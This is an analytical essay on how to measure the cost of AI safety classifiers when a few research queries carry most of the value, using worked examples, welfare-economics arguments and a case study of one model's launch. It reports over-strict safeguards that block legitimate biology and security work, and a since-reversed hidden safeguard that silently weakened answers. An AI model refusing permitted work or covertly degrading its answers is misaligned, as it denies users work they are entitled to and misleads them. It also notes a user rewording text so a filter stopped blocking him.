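# Measuring the cost of AI safety classifiers when a few queries carry most of the value

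## Safety classifiers, their errors and heavy-tailed value

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the AI model it guards, that checks requests or answers and stops or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run classifiers on their most capable models, largely to keep them from helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate work and harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier has the text of such a request but little information about who sent it, so it will sometimes stop people who mean no harm.

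Developers usually report the cost of a safety classifier as an affected share, which is the fraction of requests, sessions, users or organisations it flags. The published shares tend to be small. They would measure the cost well if every request were worth about the same, but that may not be true in research. If a few queries lead to most of the useful results, a classifier that flags one request in a thousand could destroy much of a model's value to science or almost none of it, depending on whether it flags those queries.

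### From score to answer, refusal or fallback

The developer first writes down what the classifier should and should not let through, then trains it on examples of both. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making bioweapons and half harmless. The trained classifier gives each new request a score, typically between 0 and 1, which one can read as a rough probability that the request breaks the rules. It flags requests that score above a threshold set by the developer and lets the rest through to the model as usual.

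The mathematics does not determine where to set the threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) started from a refusal rate they could tolerate and chose the threshold at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

A system may score a request more than once. A classifier that uses little compute can screen all traffic and send only suspicious requests to a larger one that uses more. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested one version in which about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. A false flag at the first stage then uses extra computing time, but users don't notice it. Some classifiers keep scoring while the model writes, so they can raise a flag halfway through an answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, files, web search results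 and the model's stored memory can trigger a block, as well as what the user typed.

What happens to a flagged request depends on the developer and the product. The request may be refused, or a less capable model may answer it as a fallback. Anthropic's apps use a fallback by default for Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model released in June 2026. Flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Programmers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. If they have, a flag also sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. One flag can therefore determine which model answers a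 long run of requests that no classifier flagged.

For some of its models, OpenAI delays the response while it runs a further check, then shows or withholds the response. It may also offer the user a retry on a faster, less capable model. OpenAI warns that an account that has recently sent many risky-looking requests can face this check on all its requests for a while, whatever their subject.

### False positives, false negatives and intended blocks

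A safety classifier makes a false negative when it lets through a request that the developer's rules forbid, and a false positive when it flags a request that the rules allow. False positives can affect work unrelated to the danger the classifier is meant to guard against. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its model Astra might slow, pause or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

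Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million requests are harmful. At a high threshold, the classifier catches 70 of them and flags 100 harmless requests. At a lower threshold, it catches 90 and flags 1,000 harmless requests, which is 45 more false positives for each additional catch. At a still lower threshold, it catches 99 and flags 10,000, which is 1,000 more false positives for each additional catch. Researchers draw this tradeoff as a curve, with the share of harmful requests caught on one axis and the share of harmless requests flagged on the other. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, while a better classifier shifts the curve and can reduce both errors at once.

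Even at the high threshold in this example, most of the flagged requests were innocent, because real attacks are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the comparison with medical testing, where a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Developers who consider a false negative much worse than a false positive will deliberately choose a low threshold. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave that model a much wider margin than any earlier launch and accepted that the classifier would block many more benign requests.

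None of this applies to intended blocks, which are requests that the rules deliberately cover even though the user means no harm. Anthropic's biology rules for Fable 5 cover virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company wrote in August 2026 that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". If a virologist asks Fable 5 about a vaccine strain and gets an answer from Opus 5, the classifier has worked as its designers wanted, but the virologist still has to use a weaker model.

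Cybersecurity has the same division. In its draft framework for grading jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Exploit development and penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission, count as high-risk dual use. Anthropic acknowledges that they are part of these professionals' daily work but intends to block them until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. Debugging is benign, so blocking it is a false positive. Low-risk dual use is less clear, because Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin. These blocks are best counted as false positives, since Anthropic does not consider the category highly concerning and the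 requests are blocked because of where the threshold is set.

Published sources do not always distinguish classifier errors from correct refusals under broad rules. Anthropic's August post defines false positives as flags on content outside the rules' scope, but also uses the term for the biology users it knowingly shut out at launch, when it blocked almost all biology queries. A reported fall in "false positives" can therefore come from a more accurate classifier or from narrower rules. A low false positive rate also does not show that few legitimate users are blocked. Anthropic charges customers for biology refusals that arrive before any output because, it says, biology is among the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, yet the same help page advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology. Both statements can be true, because a broad rule applied accurately produces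 few errors but still blocks many biologists. Better training data would do little for those biologists, who need a narrower rule or trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users looser safeguards.

### What "5% affected" counts

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The blogger cozypet, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objected to counting by session. A session may contain only a question or two when a person is chatting, but hundreds of calls when an agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, is running, and each call could be flagged.

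The arithmetic supports the objection. If a classifier flagged one request in 2,000 at random, it would affect 0.05% of sessions with a single request, about 5% of sessions with 100 requests and 39% of sessions with 1,000. Real flags cluster by subject, so the same number of flags would affect fewer sessions than this, but longer sessions would still be more likely to be flagged.

A small example shows how much a classifier's measured effect can depend on the unit counted. Ten people in a laboratory use a model for a day. Nine of them each hold two conversations of ten requests. The tenth, a toxicologist, has an agent do two jobs of 410 requests each. The classifier flags one request, the 101st of the second job, and the fallback model takes over for the rest of that job.

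| What one counts | Total | Affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the classifier flagged | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Requests the weaker model answered | 1,000 | 310 | 31% |
| Sessions | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Users | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Organisations | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Every row describes the same day, so a developer could truthfully publish any one of them. A reader who saw only "5% affected" would not learn that the one affected person sent 82% of the laboratory's requests.

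Gaps of this kind appear in real data. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For signs of psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The share of users was thus five to seven times the share of messages, though these figures measure how common each topic is, not how often it is blocked.

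Affected organisations need to be counted separately, because a developer may restrict a whole organisation at once. If a customer's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI sends a warning. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar temporary suspension, which can apply to the whole organisation if it has not given each user a separate identifier. Colleagues who never sent a suspicious request then lose access too.

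### Heavy tails

Counting by user or by organisation still treats all users equally. Whether this simplification is harmless depends on how value is spread.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare, very large values make up much of the total. Wealth is an example. If someone with $100 billion joins a thousand people who own $100,000 each, the newcomer holds 99.9% of the group's wealth. A survey that missed the newcomer would underestimate average wealth by a factor of about a thousand. Human height is not heavy-tailed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 2.72 metres, about 1.6 times the height of an average man. If he joined a thousand average men, the mean height would rise by about a millimetre, so a survey that missed him would still get the average nearly right.

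The simplest measure of such concentration is the top share, the proportion of a total held by a given fraction of the largest cases, such as the share of wealth held by the richest 1%. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The tail index, α, is a parameter of the power law, a distribution in which the fraction of cases larger than x equals (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest value the law covers. It determines how quickly large cases become rare. Doubling x divides the number of cases above it by 2^α. If wealth follows a power law with α = 2, a quarter of the people who own more than $1 million own more than $2 million, and a quarter of those own more than $4 million. A lower α means a heavier tail. As long as α is above 1, the largest fraction q of cases holds a share q^(1−1/α) of the total. The top 1% then holds about 5% of the total when α is 3, 10% when α is 2,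 22% when α is 1.5 and 53% when α is 1.16, the value behind the familiar rule that a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total. When α is 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, and in real samples the largest case or two can dominate the sum.

A lognormal distribution can look much like a power law over most of its range. It arises when many independent factors multiply together, so that the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Each time a value threshold is doubled, a larger proportion of the remaining cases falls below it than at the previous doubling, whereas under a power law that proportion is constant. A lognormal's tail therefore eventually thins out faster, and its average is always finite.

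In both a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2 and a power law with α of about 1.27, the top 1% of cases holds about 37% of the total value. But the top one in 10,000 holds about 4% under the lognormal and about 14% under the power law. Someone who had measured only the top 1% could not tell which distribution applied or how much of the value depended on a very few cases.

Suppose the value of research queries followed a power law with α = 1.16. The most valuable 0.1% of queries would hold about 39% of the total value. A classifier that flags 0.1% of queries might flag exactly those, if the most valuable work is in virology, or it might flag none of them. The share of queries affected would be 0.1% in either case. Should the cost of a safety classifier be measured by the share of queries it affects or by the share of value lost?

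## Counting affected requests or weighting them by value

A formula links the two measures. It covers all legitimate requests in some period, including those that the rules deliberately block, but excludes malicious ones. Let v be the value of a request, and let f be 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if it does not. The affected share, p, is the average of f. The loss fraction, d, is the fraction of a flagged request's value that the user loses after any fallback, retry or switch to another tool. Suppose for now that d is the same for every flagged request.

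The value-weighted loss is the value lost on flagged legitimate requests divided by the value of all legitimate requests. Writing E for an average over all requests,

value-weighted loss = d × E[f × v] / E[v]

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. So E[f × v] = p × E[v] + Cov(f, v), and therefore

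value-weighted loss = d × (p + Cov(f, v) / E[v])

If flags are uncorrelated with value, the covariance is zero and the loss is d × p, so counting is accurate apart from the factor d. The count understates the loss if the classifier tends to flag valuable requests and overstates it if the classifier tends to flag low-value ones.

The expression in brackets also equals p times the ratio of the average value of a flagged request to the average value of all requests. If flagged requests are worth 50 times the average, a classifier that flags 0.1% of requests affects 5% of the total value.

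Economists use the same identity to study productivity. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) starts from a method that Olley and Pakes published in 1996. The method splits an industry's productivity, weighted by market share, into the unweighted average over firms and the covariance between market share and productivity. Replacing firms with requests, market share with share of total value, and productivity with the flag gives the formula above. According to Melitz and Polanec, much recent research attributes substantial parts of the changes in aggregate productivity to the covariance.

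### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens a million legitimate requests. Most are everyday questions worth $1 each, some are professional tasks worth $20 each, and 100 are research queries worth $10,000 each. The classifier flags the research queries far more often because they look more dangerous.

| Value of each request | Requests | Total value | Flag rate | Flagged requests | Flagged value |
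|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 990,000 | $990,000 | 0.05% | 495 | $495 |
| $20 | 9,900 | $198,000 | 5% | 495 | $9,900 |
| $10,000 | 100 | $1,000,000 | 40% | 40 | $400,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | $2,188,000 | 0.10% | 1,030 | $410,395 |

The classifier affects about 0.10% of requests but 18.8% of the value. If the fallback model preserves three quarters of the value of a flagged request, d is 0.25 and the value-weighted loss is 4.7%. Multiplying the share of requests affected by the same d would give 0.026%, which is too low by a factor of 182 because the average flagged request is worth $398 and the average request is worth $2.19.

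Nearly all of this difference comes from 40 flags on research queries. If the classifier flagged these queries at the same 0.05% rate as everyday questions, it would probably flag none of them. The affected share of requests would fall only from 0.103% to 0.099%, while the affected share of value would fall from 18.8% to 0.5%. A developer who monitored only the share of requests would be unlikely to notice the change.

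The correlation between flags and value in this example is only 0.13, which most researchers would call weak. It still matters a lot because the standard deviation of the values is about 46 times their mean. When value is heavy-tailed, counting affected requests can therefore be inaccurate even if flags and value are only weakly correlated.

Assuming that every affected request loses the same fraction of its value can mislead in a similar way. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly Radar used Claude to produce a daily digest of technology news until the safeguards on one model, Sonnet 5, began to block it. Claude traced the problem to the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in the description of a news site. Loukides reworded the descriptions and started a new session, and the digest worked again. He lost some time and the context of the old conversation. A toxicologist whose question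 only the strongest model can answer might lose nearly all the value of a blocked request.

Suppose users lose 5% of the value of flagged $1 and $20 requests but 50% of the value of flagged $10,000 requests. The average loss fraction over the 1,030 flagged requests is just under 7%. Multiplying it by the 18.8% of value affected gives a loss of 1.3% of total value, but the actual loss is 9.2%. If the loss fraction d varies across requests, the formula needs an average of d weighted by the value of the flagged requests.

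### How much value a small share can hold

The shape of the value distribution limits how large the loss can be, even though the covariance can't be calculated from a published affected share. The loss is largest when the classifier flags exactly the most valuable requests. Under a power law (also called a Pareto distribution), those requests hold the top share of value given earlier, p^(1−1/α). Multiplying this share by d gives the largest possible loss.

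In the original system card for Fable 5, the technical document released with the model, Anthropic described safeguards that would make Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier language models, without telling the user. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic replaced them with a visible fallback. The table treats "traffic" as requests and shows how much value 0.03% of requests could hold.

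| Tail index α | Flags hit exactly the most valuable requests | Flags fall at random within the top 1% | Flags hit exactly the least valuable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45% | 0.14% | 0.020% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.30% | 0.015% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.65% | 0.010% |
| 1.16 | 33% | 1.6% | 0.004% |

Which row applies to research is an empirical question. The upper bound is also very hard to reach, because classifiers are designed to detect danger, not value. Even if all of a classifier's flags fell at random within the most valuable 1% of requests, they would affect only 1.6% of the value, though that is still more than 50 times the share of requests affected.

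Reducing the number of flags lowers the upper bound only a little when the tail is heavy. If Anthropic cut the share of requests affected tenfold, to 0.003%, the bound would fall from 0.45% to 0.10% with α = 3, but only from 33% to 24% with α = 1.16. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) states that the classifiers for frontier AI development should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research". This could be true whether the flagged requests are the most or the least valuable.

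The same issue arises when people estimate the cost of other safety measures. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) proposes that developers reserve expensive, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. Gooen argues that making 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive would add only about 10% to the total bill. This holds if those actions previously cost about as much as the average action. If they already used 2% of the computing budget, the bill would roughly triple.

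### Arguments for counting

Counting requests gives more weight to people who send more of them. In the laboratory described earlier, one toxicologist sent 82% of the requests and would get 82% of the weight. Some people may still favor counting requests because they think a developer owes all its users the same service, and a student's question about a lab result then counts as much as a drug company's question about a molecule. Counting users would fit that view better, though it would still leave out people who would benefit from the research without using the model, such as future patients.

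Counting also seems to spare the developer from judging whose work matters. It is hard to compare the worth of a vaccine project with that of a new compiler. Governments face a similar difficulty when they decide whether a benefit to a poor person should count for more than the same benefit to a rich one. The OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* concedes that there is "no easy answer" to what the weights should be, and *Valuing lives equally* says that governments weight everyone's income changes equally partly because all weights appear arbitrary.

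However, Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, note that an "unweighted" analysis still uses weights, which are all equal. Counting requests is the same as multiplying each request's value by 1/v in the value-weighted loss, so that every request counts as 1 and the loss becomes d × p. Somebody might defend those weights, but they are hardly neutral, because in the worked example a dollar of value in a research query counts only one ten-thousandth as much as a dollar of value in an everyday question.

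Developers make such judgements anyway. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In effect, it judged that earlier access for other users was worth more than what biologists would lose in the meantime.

The better argument for counting is that outsiders can check the result. An auditor with access to the logs can verify how many requests a classifier flagged, whereas the value of a request is an estimate, often made by researchers who have reason to overstate it after losing access or by a developer who has reason to understate it. This supports publishing counts, but it doesn't justify publishing only a single overall count. A developer could report the flag rate in each stratum, meaning each group of requests that it measures separately. An auditor could check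 these rates, which are 0.05%, 5% and 40% in the worked example, without judging the value of any request, and readers could apply whatever values they thought right.

### Arguments for weighting

The basic case for weighting is that people care about what they can do with a model, which a count of interruptions measures poorly. In *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* (2026), the analyst firm Constellation Research applies this argument to the launch of Fable 5. It argues that Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions misses the point, because a tiny percentage of use can include the people whose work matters most, such as AI labs, security researchers, chip designers and advanced coding teams. Constellation Research accepts that the average rate is what matters for a consumer product.

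This argument is about importance to the market, which can differ from importance to human welfare. A hedge fund may pay far more for an answer than a malaria laboratory can, so weighting requests by what users would pay gives the hedge fund's request more weight.

Welfare economists have argued about this problem for decades. Conventional cost–benefit analysis adds up what people would pay for a benefit and counts every dollar equally. A value-weighted loss based on willingness to pay works the same way. Fleurbaey and Hammitt object that this favours the wealthy, who can pay more for the same improvement. They also show that the total can favour two people swapping circumstances and then favour swapping back, because whoever gains from each swap ends up better off and can pay more for it.

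One remedy is distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. The abstract of *Benefit–cost analysis and distributional weights* describes weights inversely proportional to income. In *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, Acland and Greenberg call weights that correct the bias in willingness to pay "utility-weights". *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) gives a US household with the median income a weight of 1, one at the 25th percentile ($40,000 a year) about 2.5, and one at the 75th percentile ($138,000) about 0.5.

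Weights like these would raise the importance of the malaria laboratory's request relative to the hedge fund's. The measure would still differ from a count of requests, because a request that matters a great deal to its user would outweigh a trivial one from the same user.

Acland also limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5, so that effects on very poor people cannot overwhelm those on everyone else. Capping the value of any single request would similarly limit the influence of a few huge values. In the worked example, a cap of $1,000 would reduce the affected share of value from 18.8% to 3.9%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of cap. Acland admits that the caps are arbitrary and argues that analysts should agree on one set so that their results are comparable.

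Governments and economists have not settled whether to use distributional weights. British guidance provides for them, as did the guidance that the Biden administration issued for US regulators in 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded in 2025. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the nine experts who reviewed the US proposal thought its changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised. The economist Glenn Blomquist would base the main estimate on market values and give weighted estimates only as a supplement. A developer could likewise publish the value-weighted loss first at users' own valuations and then with distributional weights, so readers could see what the weights change.

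None of these adjustments captures spillovers, the benefits of research to people other than the researcher. For example, a scientist's willingness to pay for an answer leaves out most of what a new drug is worth to patients. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a similar argument about the safeguards on AI development. He granted that the safeguards would affect only a small percentage of users, but argued that those users include people who help the world outside the leading labs use and understand AI, which he considers crucial to keeping the technology safe.

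Spillovers can also be harmful. Anthropic introduced these safeguards because it feared that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable protections. Lambert and Anthropic thus disagree about whether the same spillover is good or bad. In dual-use research generally, the queries with the greatest potential benefit may also carry the greatest risk. Giving more weight to valuable requests makes the losses from a classifier look larger, which is misleading unless one also estimates the harm it prevents.

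### Balancing lost value against prevented harm

The standard way to compare the two comes from cost-sensitive classification, the study of classifiers whose errors have unequal costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the rule that one should choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, and H the harm that a full answer to a harmful request would do, beyond what the attacker could do with the fallback model. A legitimate user whose request the classifier blocks loses d × v. Blocking then has the lower expected cost when

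q × H > (1 − q) × d × v

and the threshold for q is

q* = (d × v) / (d × v + H)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same threshold in general terms, as the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. The rule also applies to intended blocks, since a virologist loses d × v whether or not the developer considers the block an error.

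Suppose H is $1 million and d is 0.25. The developer should then block a $1 request if the chance that it is harmful exceeds about one in four million, and a $10,000 request if the chance exceeds about one in 400. If misuse of the $10,000 request would also do 10,000 times as much harm, the two thresholds are the same. A better fallback reduces d, which justifies a lower threshold because blocking an innocent user then loses less of the request's value.

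Banks face a similar decision with card payments. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a genuine one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a genuine one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, but a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%. This means it can be right to refuse a large payment that is almost certainly genuine.

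A bank knows the size of each payment, but an AI developer can only guess the value of a request from its text and what it knows about the user. If the developer set a higher threshold for requests that looked like valuable research, attackers would have a reason to make their requests look like research too. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers already disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Trusted access avoids part of this problem because it relies on who the user is. Vetting a user lowers q for that user, so the same request can fall below the threshold.

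The rule also requires consistent accounting. Elkan criticises a table of costs that came with a dataset on German loan applicants. The table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to rejecting someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a bank that rejects an applicant has the same amount of money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of rejection should have the same entry. The table mixed actual losses with missed profits, measured from different starting points. Someone assessing a safety classifier could make a similar mistake by counting the value of answered requests as a benefit and the value of blocked requests as a loss, which would count the same loss twice.

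Finally, q has to be a probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) explains that a score that only ranks cases is not enough. A classifier's scores can be misleading if harmful requests were much more common in its training data than they are in real use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on prompts, half of which were harmful. Suppose a score of 0.99 meant a 99% chance of harm in such data. If only 100 in a million real requests are harmful, Elkan's formula for adjusting to a new base rate gives a probability of about 1% for that score. Developers can avoid the conversion by trying many thresholds on a separate sample and choosing the one with the lowest total cost, but they still need figures for both kinds of error.

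These figures determine whether weighting requests by value instead of counting them would change a developer's decision. In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests in a million, the last lowering of the threshold produced 1,000 more false positives for each additional harmful request caught. If those false positives are of average value, $2.19, and users lose a quarter of it, each additional catch costs about $550. If they are worth $398, like the flagged requests in the worked example, each catch costs about $100,000. The developer should lower the threshold in both cases if a harmful request would do $1 million of damage on average, and in neither case if it would do $100. Between about $550 and $100,000 of damage, the decision depends on the measure. At $10,000, if flagged requests are worth $398, a developer who assumed they were of average value would lower the threshold and destroy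 about ten times as much value as the harm prevented.

Loukides thinks current safeguards are clearly too strict. Anthropic wrote when it launched Fable 5 that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". It defended the strict biology rules by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, but it didn't publish an estimate of the expected harm. Such an estimate would be very uncertain, but without one, neither the share of requests affected nor the value-weighted loss can show that a threshold is too strict.

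## What developers report from live use

Developers publish more about how often their classifiers intervene than about the value of the work interrupted. The published rates are hard to compare because the unit, the traffic measured and the definition of "false positive" differ between announcements.

### The Constitutional Classifiers papers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, January 2025) reported one of the earliest figures, for classifiers that Anthropic had trained to block information about chemical weapons. These raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The false positive rate was 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers high-school and college chemistry, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, which specialists wrote to be hard even for other experts. A chemist whose questions resembled GPQA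 would have set off the classifier about one time in four, far more often than a student with homework questions.

This would barely have shown up in the production figure. If questions like those in GPQA made up 0.1% of traffic, a flag rate of 26.05% would add 0.026 percentage points to the total. If Anthropic had eliminated all of these false positives, the increase in refusals would have fallen from 0.38 points to about 0.35. Benchmark questions differ from what chemists ask in practice, so 26% can't be taken as the rate that working chemists experienced. But the example shows that one group's flag rate can be many times the overall rate while barely affecting it.

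The 0.38-point figure is an increase over what the model already refused by itself, and it includes refusals of requests that really were about chemical weapons. It also covers only Claude.ai, so it leaves out programmers and companies that use the model through the API.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for a successor system. This figure was the flag rate in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic but does not act on the scores. No user got a refusal, so the test could not show how users would respond to one. A chemist who gets a refusal might rephrase the question three times and set off three more flags, or might give up.

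The figures that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare directly, 0.38 and 0.05, measure different things, so the fall doesn't establish a sevenfold improvement. The first is a rise in refusals caused by classifiers for chemical weapons, while the second is the flag rate of a system that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new system probably does interrupt fewer people, but an overall rate can't show whether it interrupts fewer graduate chemists.

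### The launch of Fable 5

Both systems looked for a fairly narrow set of weapons-related requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried that well-resourced attackers would use the model for dangerous research, and that the model had become much better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. They did this better than specialised protein models, without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5 to hand most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

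That decision is compatible with the published figure that fewer than 5% of sessions fall back. Suppose that 3% of sessions concern biology or chemistry, and that 90% of those fall back, along with 1% of all other sessions. The overall fallback rate is then 3.7%. A biologist would find the model close to useless for work, even though the developer could correctly report that more than 96% of sessions ran without a fallback.

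Anthropic published the figure on the day of release and attributed it to "early data", without breaking it down by subject or customer. The early testers it named included the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC, which have little reason to ask about virology. If the early users were mostly companies like these, the rate among the general public could have been higher. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, wrote that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

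A session rate also counts a fallback in Anthropic's apps and an outright refusal through the API equally, as one affected session each, even though the loss fraction could be small for one customer and close to 1 for another. The difference between fallbacks and refusals also led outside testers to score the model in different ways, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

It is harder to say how much a biologist lost by getting Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had its own scientists compare molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Mythos 5 is the version of the same model with some safeguards lifted. This result suggests a real loss, but a preference rate does not measure its size. If the better hypothesis is usually only a little better, the loss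 fraction is small. If one hypothesis in a thousand leads to a drug that the weaker model would have missed, most of the loss comes from that one query, which would barely change the preference rate.

Figures from live use also omit people who have stopped asking. In the worked example given earlier, the classifier flagged 40 out of 100 research queries. If the researchers who send half of those queries give up on the model and nothing else changes, the classifier will flag about 20. The developer's published rate will fall even though the researchers have lost more. Some customers may never have started using the model. Anthropic required 30 days' storage of all traffic on models of this class, partly to help it find false positives, so an organisation that does not allow its data to be stored could not have used Fable 5. Anthropic later relaxed this requirement for eligible customers.

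### The hidden safeguard on AI development

The hidden safeguard on frontier AI development had no fallback. In the original system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic listed three possible ways to weaken Fable 5's answers: altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and using parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which retrains a small part of the model).

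Anthropic's estimates of 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations together give a rough idea of how severely the safeguard would have affected those organisations. If they made up exactly 0.1% of customers, accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average amount of traffic, Fable 5 would have weakened its answers to about 30% of their requests. If they were large customers that sent 5% of all traffic, the figure would have been 0.6%. Anthropic did not publish their share of traffic, so readers cannot tell which figure is closer, and the estimates do not include how many people work at those organisations.

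Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman collected many of their complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found it "appalling" to secretly lose access to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others, which would widen the power gap.

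Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, raised the objection most relevant to the value of the affected requests. He argued that the safeguard would also hold back people who build AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. The strength of this objection depends on what the classifier covers. Anthropic said it targets pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of AI chips. A hospital group that trains a small model on tumour scans would need none of these, but a group training a very large model on genetic data might need the first two. Ball and Howard's complaints are about trust and power, and would apply even if no value were lost on the affected requests.

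Anthropic argued that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical safeguard would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms. It gave up the secrecy one day after launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman. In a statement quoted by Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of safeguard entirely. Lambert had asked in his Interconnects essay why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests. In a note he added later, he wrote that the change addressed a key concern but did not fully repair the broken trust.

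Anthropic explained in a statement reproduced on Hacker News, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that a visible safeguard is easier to work around, so keeping it robust after the reversal would mean more false positives for a time. The 0.03% estimate therefore describes a safeguard that Anthropic no longer uses, and its replacement may well affect a larger share of traffic.

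A safeguard can affect a larger share of requests and still cause a smaller loss. Someone who sees a fallback notice can switch to another tool at once. Someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it for weeks, and could lose more than the request was worth. Suppose the hidden safeguard destroyed all the value of each affected request and the visible one destroys a quarter. If the visible safeguard affects twice as many requests of similar value, the total value lost is still half as large. The reversal would look like a mistake to anyone who judged it only by the share of traffic affected.

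### What the later reductions measure

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users would see far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and doctors would get more help with clinical tasks. Professional research requests would still go to Opus 5.

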